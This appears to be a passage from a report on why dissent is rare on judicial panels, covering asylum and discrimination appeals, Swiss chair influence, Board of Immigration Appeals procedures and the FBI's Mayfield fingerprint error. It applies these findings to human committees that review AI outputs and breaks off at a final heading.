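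The working paper also covers 977 published decisions on sex discrimination and harassment from 1995 to 2002, drawn from other circuits. Here 93% of decisions were unanimous, and the judges had initially agreed in about 57%. The dissenter's cost was 3.21, close to the gap of 2.98 between the median appointees of the two parties. The majority's cost was zero. Minority judges kept quiet in these cases too, but majorities didn't give way to them. (Fischman writes that a third of compromises favoured the minority in both sets of cases, but with a majority cost of zero this can only be true of asylum.)

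He suggests that judges defer to a colleague more readily in cases that set no precedent and attract little attention. That is plausible, but the two sets of cases differ in subject and circuit as well as in whether the rulings were published. They also differ in how much the judges responded to the same features of a case. In sex discrimination cases, the cutoff varied widely from case to case, with a standard deviation of 2.75, so a strong claim moved all three judges in the same direction. In asylum cases, the standard deviation was only 0.44, and the result depended mostly on which judges sat on the panel. Under the model, the most generous asylum panel has an 85% chance of favouring the claimant, while more than a hundred other panels have a chance below 1%.

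Most earlier research on panel effects compared judges' votes according to the party of the president who appointed their colleagues. Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Lisa Ellman did this in 2004, using the same project that supplied Fischman's sex discrimination data. They concluded that judges do not vote independently of one another, although they found no link between party and votes in criminal appeals. Fischman reaches the same conclusion about independence without relying on party, which he considers a crude measure because appointees of the same party differ so much. About a quarter of the Ninth Circuit judges in his data, including appointees of both parties, would almost never have granted asylum if they had decided alone.

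A judge who disagrees may also join the majority in return for influence over the wording of the opinion, which will guide later cases. In *Trading Votes for Reasoning*, Choi and Gulati examine whether judges on politically mixed panels make this trade. It would be worth much less in the asylum cases, because most of the opinions set no precedent.

### Persuasion as a rival explanation

Fischman's model assumes that judges never learn from one another. If a judge changes her vote because a colleague points out a fact she missed, the model counts the change as giving way to avoid a dissent. Some of what Fischman measures as a cost of dissent may therefore be persuasion.

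*Can Words Get in the Way?* (Iaryczower, Shi and Shum, 2016) starts from the opposite assumption, that judges share a goal but hold different evidence. It studies 3,239 criminal appeals from a database covering 1925 to 1996. In its model, the trial court either made a legal error or didn't, and each of the three judges has private evidence that points the right way with probability q. All three want the right answer, but some need to be surer than others before they overturn a conviction or sentence. They discuss the case and then vote. The researchers found that competent judges with quite different leanings could produce as many unanimous votes as the data contain, without any wish to compromise or present a united front. A high rate of unanimity therefore doesn't prove that judges are suppressing disagreement.

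To justify their assumption, Iaryczower and colleagues show that a judge's vote varied with characteristics of the other judges on the panel, such as their political experience. This pattern would appear if judges shared information, but also if they disliked dissenting. The test rules out the possibility that judges ignored one another, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Fischman's own estimates give some support to his account of the asylum cases. Persuasion should be easiest where judges respond to the same facts, but the asylum judges hardly seemed to do so. Majorities also gave way more in asylum cases than in sex discrimination cases, where the strength of the case mattered more. This evidence is indirect because both estimates come from the model that leaves persuasion out.

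Even honest discussion can make a panel's decisions worse, as a hypothetical example from Iaryczower and colleagues shows. Before three judges see any evidence, the chance that the trial court erred is 50%. Each judge then gets evidence that is right 90% of the time. One judge will overturn if she thinks the chance of an error is at least 25%, while the other two need 60%. If each voted on her own evidence, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time.

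The model represents discussion by an imaginary mediator, who hears each judge's evidence and recommends a vote to each. In one possible equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that no judge could improve on by changing only her own part in it, the court overturns about 26% of the time whatever the evidence, and is right only half the time. The mediator may recommend that the first judge uphold even when she has evidence of an error. She considers only the situations in which her vote would decide the case, and works out that there is a 91.5% chance that both colleagues have evidence pointing the other way. The chance of an error is then about 17%, which is below her 25% threshold, so she is correct to uphold, but the panel loses the use of her evidence.

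The data are consistent with many combinations of competence, leanings and equilibrium, so the researchers compared error rates with and without discussion across all of them. Discussion tended to reduce errors when judges had very different leanings or weak evidence, and to increase them when judges were like-minded and well informed. A judge with a strong leaning changes her vote only for a convincing reason, so a discussion that conveys little information can't persuade everyone on a divided panel. Like-minded judges are easier to sway, and when they have good evidence, each takes the others' apparent views more seriously.

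The estimates of harm and benefit depend on how often trial courts make mistakes, which nobody knows. The benefit appears when the researchers assume an error in 20% of appeals, close to the share that the courts overturned. If they assume 50%, discussion between very different judges does less harm than discussion between similar ones but no longer has a net benefit. Even the best possible discussion would generally have produced only slightly better results than voting without talking.

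### A chair who drafts and two judges who sign

In the autumn of 2007, two men from Guinea appealed to Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court after the migration authorities had turned down their asylum claims. Both said they had fled political persecution, and neither had identity papers. On 13 September, three judges upheld the decision to refuse the first man asylum. On 23 October, the same three judges sent the second man's case back to the authorities because they thought the authorities had not taken enough account of the violence in Guinea. A judge from the centre-right Free Democratic Party chaired the first panel, and a judge from the centrist Christian Democrats chaired the second.

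Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, use this pair of cases to introduce a study of how much the chair matters. The court's software assigns three judges to each appeal and decides which of them will chair. The chair reads the file and has a clerk draft a decision. The second and third judges, in turn, read the file and the draft, then agree or propose changes. If the three can't reach a consensus, they take a majority vote. The court publishes the decision without saying how anyone voted, so no judge has to write a public dissent. But a judge still has to study the file closely enough to find out whether she disagrees and, if she does, persuade at least one colleague.

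The researchers analysed 1,739 appeals that asylum seekers lodged in 2007, of which the court granted 19.4%. They couldn't see individual votes, so they tested which of several rules for combining three judges' preferences into one decision best predicted the outcomes as the panels' membership changed. A rule under which the chair always decides did about as well as majority rule. A mixture of the two did better than either, with the chair's preference deciding 45% of cases and majority rule the other 55%.

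The 45% is the share of cases in which the chair's view settled the outcome, but in many of those cases at least one colleague would have agreed with the chair anyway. If the chair and the majority wanted different results in, say, one case in ten, the chair would have overridden the majority in about 4.5% of all cases. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 17% to 77%. The study does establish fairly well that the chair had more influence than one vote in three and less than complete control.

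Chairs with long service had more influence. The chair's preference decided an estimated 66% of cases under senior chairs, who had served an average of 14.8 years, and 31% under junior chairs, who had averaged 4.8 years. The intervals around these estimates overlap a good deal, but the researchers put the probability of a real difference at 92%. Colleagues may be reluctant to disagree with a senior judge, or they may reasonably expect an experienced chair to make fewer mistakes.

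The judges differed by party in the expected direction. The figures below, calculated for claimants from Sri Lanka, are the shares of appeals that judges in each group would have granted deciding alone.

| Judges' party | Preferred grant rate |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats (left) | 20.3% |
| No party | 13.9% |
| Christian Democrats (centre) | 10.6% |
| Free Democrats (centre-right) | 8.0% |
| Swiss People's Party (right) | 4.8% |

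Individual judges were further apart, from 4.6% to 34.7%. Hangartner and colleagues estimate that at least 8.4% of appeals, about one in twelve, would have ended differently before another panel. This minimum assumes that all the judges would rank the appeals in the same order of merit and disagree only about where to draw the line. If their rankings had nothing in common, the figure would be 26.9%. The researchers think the truth is nearer the lower number. (Fischman's "roughly half" counts the cases that some other panel could have decided differently, so the Ninth Circuit was not necessarily six times as inconsistent.)

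If the chair had decided every case alone, the minimum rate of inconsistency would have been 10.3% instead of 8.4%, so adding two judges to each case reduced it by less than a fifth. Hangartner and colleagues suggest that the court could discourage judges from deferring to the chair. More drastically, all three judges could review the appeal at the same time and write separate drafts, ideally without knowing who else is on the panel. The researchers warn that either change would mean much more work and, without more judges, a backlog.

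### When a check is worth the time

Hangartner and colleagues explain the chair's influence by the cost of review. The chair has to study the case in order to produce a draft. The other two can save most of that time by trusting the draft, although they will then miss some decisions they would have opposed. The researchers make this argument in words. As an illustration, it can be reduced to a simple formula, in which a reviewer checks a draft only if

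p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the draft is wrong, L is the loss the reviewer would suffer from letting a wrong draft through, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and the reviewer would give up 400 minutes of work to avoid approving one wrong draft. She checks only if p is greater than 20/400, or 5%. If she believes that fewer than one draft in twenty is wrong, she signs without checking.

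L measures how much the mistake harms the reviewer, which may be very little compared with the harm to an asylum seeker who is wrongly deported. L must also account for her chance of changing the result. If her colleagues would reject half of her valid objections, a check saves her only half as much on average, and the threshold rises to 10%. If her colleagues always accept her corrections but each takes her 100 minutes to write up, finding a mistake is worth 300 minutes to her and the threshold is 6.7%.

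A third reviewer has less reason to check than the second. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and the second reviewer catches 80% of those. Only about 2% of drafts are still wrong when they reach the third reviewer, so the third signs without checking. But the second reviewer may be counting on the third in the same way, and then neither checks.

The formula also implies that a better drafter can lead to worse decisions. If 10% of drafts are wrong and a single reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, 2% of final decisions are wrong. If the drafter improves until only 4% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer stops checking and all the mistakes go through, so the share of wrong decisions doubles to 4%. The same would apply to a reviewer who signs drafts written by an AI system.

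Reviewers probably check some cases but not all. If the Swiss judges always checked, the chair would gain nothing by drafting a decision they opposed, so most checks would be wasted. But if they never checked, the chair could decide as she pleased, and checking would become worthwhile again. Hangartner and colleagues argue that their mixture of chair rule and majority rule resembles the outcome of a game in which the other judges check some of the time.

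The study has no record of how long anyone spent on a file, so any claim about effort is an inference. The second and third judges could also be deferring because the chair knows the case best. That would be a kind of persuasion, but a weak safeguard, because a judge who relies on the chair's reading signs the ruling without independently assessing the evidence.

Experience with a subject may make decisions about it easier to check. Stobb and Kennedy, in *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases*, examined more than 4,000 cases that United States appeals courts decided between 2002 and 2017. Judges who had seen more asylum cases were more willing to challenge the immigration authorities' decisions. They also followed their own policy preferences more, so closer scrutiny did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate.

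### Single-member review at the Board of Immigration Appeals

The United States has tried removing the second and third reviewers. The Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that hears appeals from immigration judges, changed its procedures in 1999 to deal with backlogs (Baum, 2010). Its 2002 reform, which sent the surge of cases to the Second and Ninth Circuits, let a single member affirm the immigration judge's decision without writing an opinion.

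A member who sits alone has no colleagues to offend, so the collegiality cost disappears. But the effort cost becomes more lopsided, because affirming without an opinion takes almost no writing and a member who wants to reverse can't use that shortcut. In the inequality for a member's vote, B > c(no) − c(yes), c(yes) falls close to zero while c(no) stays the same. A member with moderate doubts then has more reason to affirm, which in an appeal by an immigrant usually means upholding a deportation order.

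The Board ruled in favour of asylum seekers much less often in the years after the change to single-member review, as the inequality predicts. But the Board's membership was changing too. Baum cites the legal scholar Stephen Legomsky's concern about Attorney General John Ashcroft's reassignment of judges. The remaining members may have been stricter, or more worried about their own jobs. The appeals that the Board cleared from its backlog may also have been weaker than its usual cases. Because the new review process, the reassignments and the clearing of the backlog happened at about the same time, the fall in successful appeals doesn't measure the effect of single-member review.

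In February 2026 the Justice Department went further with an interim rule, published in the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). The rule makes summary dismissal the default, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* (2026). The Board considers the merits only if a majority of its current members vote to do so within 15 days of the appeal being filed. According to NepYork's *Immigrants Facing Deportation Will Now Struggle to Appeal*, one member must first refer the appeal to the full Board, which then has ten days to vote. If the Board misses that deadline, the appeal fails.

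A federal court found several provisions of the interim rule invalid (Sury, *New BIA Procedural Rules*, 2026). The department issued a final rule on 17 November 2026. Valdez's *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17* (2026) describes the final rule as restoring some of the limits the court had struck down. The official abstract in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) describes only minor changes from the interim version. An American Enterprise Institute commentary argues that the rule denies people a fair hearing (summarised in EconoTimes, *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns*, 2026).

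The 2002 procedure made it easy for one member to affirm. Under the 2026 interim rule, an appeal fails unless one member refers it and a majority then votes for it within days, so a member too busy to read the file has the same effect on the outcome as one who has read it and found no merit in the appeal.

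## What the court findings predict for committees that review AI

Judges and AI reviewers do different jobs, so the court findings can only suggest what to look for on an AI committee. They lead to five predictions, any of which could turn out to be wrong.

### Five predictions

Reviewers will agree less often than their unanimous approvals suggest. On the Ninth Circuit's asylum panels, 95% of decisions were unanimous, but Fischman estimated that the judges had agreed from the start in only about half of cases. A committee that reviews AI can test this more directly by having each member record a view before the discussion and say anonymously after the vote whether the decision was right. The prediction is wrong if members who voted with the majority nearly always say the decision was right, including those who changed their minds during the discussion.

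Dissent will become rarer as each reviewer gets more cases. Busier circuits had fewer dissents, and dissents fell slightly in the Ninth Circuit when its immigration appeals surged. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said that people who oversee algorithms are also "on a tight schedule" (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). An organisation could test this prediction by randomly assigning outputs to committees with long and short queues. The prediction would be wrong if both kinds of committee dissented at the same rate.

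A draft will influence a committee's decision more than a single vote would. On the Swiss asylum panels that Hangartner and colleagues studied, the drafting judge's view settled an estimated 45% of cases. An AI that drafts decisions has no vote, and the team that presents a new system for release may not have one, but both choose what the reviewers read first. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of this influence, because reviewers can rightly accept a good draft. A better test would give several committees the same case, some with a draft that recommends approval and others with a draft that recommends refusal. If the recommendation made no difference to their decisions, the prediction would fail.

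Small standing committees will dissent less than committees drawn from a large pool. When 30 reviewers sit in random groups of three, a reviewer has a 7% chance of sitting with a particular colleague on the next case. On a standing committee of three, she is certain to sit with the same colleagues again, so she has more reason to stay on good terms with them. This prediction has the weakest court evidence of the five. Circuits with more judges had more dissents, but after the Fifth Circuit was divided, caseload explained the fall in dissents and the number of judges had no significant effect. Epstein and colleagues also note that relations among Supreme Court justices have ranged from very poor to good with no apparent link to how often they dissented. If standing and rotating committees with the same workload dissented equally often, the prediction would be wrong.

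Committee members will dissent more when somebody with power acts on dissents. Both the Supreme Court and the full circuit courts were more likely to take up a case if it had a dissent. That gives judges a reason to dissent, but it doesn't show that they dissent more when a response is more likely. On the D.C. Circuit, most judges kept dissenting almost as often after rehearings became rare. An organisation could test the prediction by giving some committees a senior official who must answer every dissent and can stop the decision. The prediction fails if those committees record no more dissents than the others.

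### A committee of three

Suppose three reviewers check an AI system's drafts, and each would privately reject 10% of them, independently of the others. All three would approve 72.9% of the drafts and all three would reject 0.1%, so they disagree about the remaining 27%. If a quarter of the disagreements end in a recorded dissent (d = 0.25), 6.8% of all drafts have one.

The workload then doubles while the quality of the drafts stays the same. In the circuits, the elasticity of dissent (the percentage change in dissents for each 1% change in caseload) was about −0.7. If that held here, the dissent rate would be multiplied by 2^(−0.7), or 0.62, and fall to about 4.2%. The last column of the table shows the same fall when the workload stays the same but the AI improves until each reviewer would reject only 5.9% of its drafts.

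| Per 1,000 drafts | Normal load | Double load | Normal load, better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree | 270 | 270 | 166 |
| Recorded dissents | 68 | 42 | 42 |
| Disagreements without a dissent | 202 | 228 | 124 |

A manager who sees only the recorded dissents can't distinguish the situation in the second column from the one in the third, and may congratulate the developers when the reviewers are just overworked.

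The 4.2% is a rough guess, because the courts' load rose by only about a third over fifteen years, much less than a doubling. The elasticity is also uncertain. Its standard error gives a range from about −0.26 to −1.17, so the dissent rate after doubling could be anywhere from 5.6% down to 3.0%. Epstein and colleagues estimate an elasticity of −0.33 for the Supreme Court, which would give 5.4%.

Constant-elasticity and straight-line models of how dissent falls with caseload give similar answers for moderate changes in caseload but very different ones for large changes. With a constant elasticity, every doubling of caseload cuts dissents by the same proportion, so they never disappear. For the Fifth Circuit, the same researchers fitted a straight line, which would reach zero dissents at roughly 300 cases per judge. The example also holds private disagreement constant, but it would fall if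 overworked reviewers read each draft less closely and noticed fewer faults, as they may.

### Why reviewers may stop checking a better AI

As an AI improves, its error rate can fall so low that a reviewer no longer has reason to check its drafts. How low it must fall depends on how much the reviewer would lose from a missed error, and the organisation or the person affected by the decision may lose far more.

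Suppose a check takes a reviewer 20 minutes and always finds the error, and she loses 400 minutes if she misses one. Checking is worth her time only if the error rate is above 5%. If the same error loses her organisation 40 hours, checking is worthwhile for the organisation at any rate above about 0.8%. Between those two rates, the organisation benefits from checks that she has no reason to make. If the AI improves from 60 errors in every 1,000 drafts to 20, she stops checking and all 20 get through.

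Developers may also fix the common errors first and leave unusual ones that do more harm. If each of the 20 remaining errors wasted 160 hours, they would waste 3,200 hours in total, while checking all 1,000 drafts would take about 333 hours. The reviewer still wouldn't check unless her own loss rose too.

A better AI can still improve the results. If her checks had caught only 80% of the original 60 errors, 12 would have got through. An unchecked AI with fewer than 12 errors per 1,000 drafts would do better.

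How much a reviewer checks depends more on the error rate it believes than on the true rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a Claude Sonnet 5.5 model that checked AI drafts against companies' financial statements. The prompt counted each lookup of a line as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the stated rate rose, though not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted. When the true rate was 30% but the prompt stated 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups. People may respond differently, but a developer who exaggerates an AI's accuracy gives them the same reason to check less.

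*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a 2026 paper that builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting any effort from reviewers grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. For example, if the AI is right 90% of the time and a 20-minute check would correct the rest, a bonus for each correct decision must be worth 200 minutes of the reviewer's time to repay the effort. At 99% it must be worth 2,000 minutes, and the organisation would pay it for nearly every decision even if nobody checked anything. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) conclude that an organisation that wants its staff to make an effort may choose to invest less in the AI's reliability.

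Even motivated reviewers have limits. Inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). An increase in applications can also outweigh an improvement in accuracy. In the paper's example, if AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

Faster checking should help because each check takes less effort. In one of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors sooner. It also made them more confident without meaningfully changing their accuracy. Overconfident reviewers may check less often, which would offset some of the benefit of faster checks.

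### How AI reviewers differ from judges

Judges with life tenure can dissent without risking their jobs. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) warns that members of a company's internal board have less protection if they argue for unwelcome measures. Outside members are more independent, but the company may still control their funding and information, and it can bury important facts in long documents. The paper recommends that nobody should be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. Without such protection, AI reviewers who dissent risk harm to their careers as well as extra work and strained relations with colleagues, so they may be less willing to dissent than judges.

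Some reviewers also own shares in the company. Suppose releasing a model would add $50,000 to the value of a reviewer's shares. Objecting costs her none of that money if her colleagues are certain to outvote her, but all of it if hers is the deciding vote. Share ownership therefore discourages objections most when they would change the result, whereas the effort of writing one is the same either way.

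Unlike judges, company reviewers may have no right to publish a dissent. In Fischman's model, majorities sometimes give way because a dissent is costly for them too. A company committee's majority has less reason to give way if nobody outside the company will read the dissent. Members can still resign in public. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, did so in 2022. Schuett and colleagues report that the company had announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. But a member can resign only once, so threatening to resign is of little use in routine cases.

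Many disagreements between appeals judges are political, and Epstein and colleagues argue that people who disagree about politics rarely persuade each other because they start from different premises. AI reviewers are more likely to disagree about facts, such as whether a test was adequate. A reviewer may then change her vote because she learned something, so a gap between first views and final votes is weaker evidence of suppressed disagreement than it would be in a court.

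AI reviewers may also agree too easily from the start, because they have similar training or rely on the same test results. If the correlation between any two reviewers' judgements is ρ, the three reviewers in the worked example disagree about 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − ρ) of the drafts. With ρ = 0.5, they disagree about 13.5% and record a dissent in 3.4%, although d is still 0.25. Dissents are rare on this committee because its members miss the same errors, and collecting their views before the discussion wouldn't uncover those errors.

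Some AI errors come to light later, as when a program crashes or a customer proves that a bill was wrong. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, instead model committees whose members never find out whether they were right and so can't build a reputation on results. A reviewer who objected to an AI output that later failed can point to her record, which makes dissent more rewarding. But if her objection succeeds, the output is never used and her colleagues may never learn whether she was right, so mostly outvoted dissenters get the chance to prove their point.

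An AI system's draft should be easier to reject than a colleague's, because the system won't be offended. But if the Swiss judges deferred to the chair mainly to save effort, people reviewing AI drafts have the same reason to defer. If the judges deferred out of respect for a senior colleague, their behaviour may not predict how reviewers treat drafts. When a committee decides whether to release a whole system, a rejection may well offend the system's sponsors, some of whom may be the reviewers' managers.

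### Reputation on committees of experts

Members may also hide disagreement to look competent. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members care about both the decision and seeming well informed. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) describes a version in which two members decide whether to go ahead with a project that would lose money on average. An able member's information is always right, while a less able member's is no better than a coin toss. If the two members' information conflicts, at least one of them must be less able.

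Suppose outsiders initially give each of a committee's two members a 50% chance of being able. They would raise this to 60% if they learned that the members' information agreed, and lower it to 33% if they learned that it conflicted. The members therefore have good reason to hide disagreement from outsiders.

When outsiders see only the decision, a committee that rejects the project might have agreed that it was bad or might have disagreed. Approval normally requires both members to have favourable information, so it looks more expert. Each member's rating is 60% after approval and 45% after rejection. If their information conflicts, the two pieces cancel out, and the project is worth v, its negative average value. They are then tempted to approve it anyway if

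λ × (0.60 − 0.45) > −v,

where λ is the weight they give to reputation.

This bias favours the unusual decision. On an AI committee that approves almost everything, the unusual decision is to refuse, so the same reasoning would make refusal look like a sign of expertise. The theory supports the prediction that unanimous votes overstate how much members agree, but it doesn't imply that AI committees approve too much.

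Renes and Visser tested the model in a laboratory, where half of the participants sat on committees and the other half evaluated them. Evaluators gave higher ratings to committees that approved the project. But when the information conflicted, committees whose pay depended on the ratings approved projects no more often than committees whose pay didn't. About half of the members who had a reputation to protect made statements that partly revealed what they knew, although the theory predicted that they would reveal nothing. People seem to be more candid than the model assumes, at least in a short experiment with strangers.

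Publishing votes doesn't reliably solve the problem. Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, finds that when votes are secret, members who care about their careers go along with existing biases, including any built into the voting rule. For example, they vote against a reform more often if it needs a supermajority. By analogy, if an AI committee needed a two-thirds majority to block a release, secret voting would discourage votes to block. But Levy's *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (2007) discusses the danger that members who vote in public may hide their private views and follow popular sentiment. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that members who must publish transcripts will settle their differences in private meetings beforehand.

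### Policies that rely on human oversight

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do so. Green argues that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. A committee that approves outputs without checking them could have the same effects, even if three people sign off instead of one.

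Later critics focus more on reviewers' working conditions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like human control, and recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone misses errors and that people need to supervise agents while the agents work. This supervision would give reviewers better evidence but also more to do. If dissent falls as workload rises, some of the problems reviewers notice would go unreported.

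Schuett and colleagues defend ethics boards as an extra layer of protection, even when they duplicate other checks. They concede that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. They suggest that boards with more cases should have more members to limit each member's workload, but add that smaller boards reach consensus more easily. If the required majority or quorum is too high, a board may be unable to act, which has the same effect as approval when a release goes ahead unless the board stops it.

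Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would catch some bad systems before caseworkers had to object to individual outputs. But whoever gives the approval will also depend on documents prepared by the agency that wants the system, and will need time to find fault with them.

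## Fingerprint and face matches checked by a second examiner

Forensic laboratories often have a second examiner check a fingerprint match before anyone acts on it. Two trained examiners can agree and still be wrong, although their agreement looks like strong evidence because two prints either come from the same finger or they don't. In 2004, three examiners at the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agreed on a false match, and an innocent man spent two weeks in custody.

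### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. In a van near one of the stations, Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators with fingerprints on it, and they sent images of the prints to the FBI through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) reconstructs what happened next.

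A computer searched the FBI's fingerprint files and listed the closest candidates for one of the prints. Terry Green, a supervisor in the fingerprint unit, compared their prints with it by eye. On 16 March he decided that the print came from Brandon Mayfield, the fourth of twenty people on one list. Mayfield was a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager.

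FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Under the procedures of the time, Massey knew that a colleague had already declared a match. He waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and confirmed the match on 19 March. Wieners also agreed, without doing a full examination. The ridges in the upper left of the print didn't fit Mayfield's finger, which gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that this part came from a separate touch.

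At least two more examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences, but neither had time to finish the comparison. One worried about the upper left area and didn't think it was a separate touch, but may have mentioned this to Green only in passing. Neither was the official verifier, so their doubts didn't stop the identification.

On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had made their own comparison of the prints and reported the result as "negativo". Two days later the FBI laboratory was still "absolutely confident" of its match, although it hadn't found out why the Spanish disagreed. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's reasoning. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but also differences they couldn't account for, including in the upper left area. Wieners had an explanation for each difference. FBI participants thought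 most of the Spanish examiners were impressed, and one reported afterwards that they all seemed satisfied. Two Spanish officials who were there told the Inspector General that they had admired the presentation but that nobody had agreed with its conclusion.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. In an affidavit, it told the court that Wieners and Massey had verified Green's "100% identification", and that it believed the Spanish were satisfied with the match. On 19 May a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, also attributed the print to Mayfield. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

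### What it cost to contradict a colleague

Under the FBI laboratory's manual, if a verifier disagreed with the first examiner, the dispute went to a supervisor or unit chief, who might have to decide that one of the two had made an error. The Inspector General thought this could discourage verifiers from declining to confirm a match. All the FBI examiners whom investigators interviewed said verifiers very rarely declined. One unit chief, Wieners, had not had to settle a single dispute since taking the post in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

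That record could mean that first examiners were careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that verifiers were reluctant to object. Members of an international panel that reviewed the case for the FBI suspected the second. One panel report said that disagreeing "was not an expected response", and one member worried that a junior verifier might not feel comfortable contradicting a supervisor.

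The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to attribute the Mayfield error to these pressures. Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning. He didn't depend on Green for assignments, reviews or promotion, and several colleagues said he wouldn't let another examiner's conclusion sway him.

Most of the causes the Inspector General identified could have misled an examiner working alone. Ten features of the Madrid print fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, which is extremely unusual. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green began to find features in the blurred parts of the Madrid print that weren't there. He and his colleagues relied on tiny details such as pores, which vary even between prints of the same finger, and explained away the differences one by one without considering how many there were. The examiners didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim when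 they made the match. By the time the Spanish objected, they knew his religion and knew that he had represented a convicted terrorist, and the Inspector General concluded that such facts probably made them less willing to reconsider.

The computer search made a close lookalike more likely. Suppose one person in ten million has a finger that fits a particular blurred print as well as Mayfield's did. An examiner who compares the print with a single suspect will almost never come across such a person by chance. A search through 47 million people, roughly the number in the FBI's databases at the time, would find four or five of them on average. Daoud's prints weren't in the database, so the computer could only find somebody similar.

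Moses's mistake helps to separate reluctance to contradict a colleague from the other causes. He didn't work for the FBI and had no colleague there to protect, although its laboratory had recommended him as one of three candidates from whom Mayfield's lawyers chose. The Inspector General took his agreement as a sign that pressure on verifiers wasn't needed to explain the error. But Moses knew the FBI's conclusion, because the court had appointed him to review it, and his independence couldn't prevent that conclusion from influencing what he saw.

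### How a blind check works

In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. In an ordinary check, a verifier who answers "no match" contradicts a colleague and starts a dispute, while one who answers "match" only has to sign. A blind verifier can't tell which answer would contradict the first examiner. If both answers also require the same notes, "no match" is about as easy to give as "match". Blind verification also removes the suggestion that there is a match to find, which would have mattered for Moses.

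If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the verifier knows that someone has already matched the prints, even when the first conclusion is hidden. An FBI review team proposed using difficult non-matching pairs as decoys in up to 10% of blind checks. But it planned only one blind check for each laboratory report, and the Inspector General pointed out that the verifier could tell which check was blind. He recommended including non-matching pairs in a small share of all verifications, and having someone other than the first examiner choose those pairs.

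Decoys also make it risky to agree without looking. If 10% of the pairs are decoys, a verifier who confirms everything has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting through twenty checks without being caught, and a 0.5% chance of getting through fifty. The decoys have to closely resemble matches, though, because a verifier can dismiss an obvious mismatch at a glance and go on approving the rest. One of the Inspector General's consultants warned that close non-matches are rare and might be difficult to supply.

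Disagreeing can become difficult again once the laboratory compares the two answers. If a supervisor then has to decide who was wrong, the verifier may let the first examiner persuade her to change her answer, and may be more cautious about disagreeing next time. The Inspector General suggested that the laboratory instead give the case to new examiners, who would start again. The original two would then not have to argue over who was right.

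By the time of the 2011 follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*, FBI examiners had to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any known print. This rule guards against the circular reasoning that misled Green. The laboratory had also introduced blind verification in certain cases, including those that rest on a single identification, according to an extract in Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*.

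Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe non-blind checks as widespread and argue that laboratories should abandon them, because a second examiner who knows the first answer tends to reinforce a mistake. They also say that researchers urgently need to establish how well blind verification works.

The extra work is one obstacle. The FBI planned to require fuller documentation from both first examiners and verifiers, and the Inspector General expected this to require many more staff or a smaller caseload. Decoys would add more work. For example, a laboratory that makes 1,000 identifications a year would need about 111 decoys to make them a tenth of all checks. If each check took two hours, the decoys would take 222 hours of examiners' time without solving any cases. Limiting blind checks to matches that rest on a single print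 saves much of this time and covers the cases where no other print would expose a mistake.

### How often a second examiner repeats a mistake

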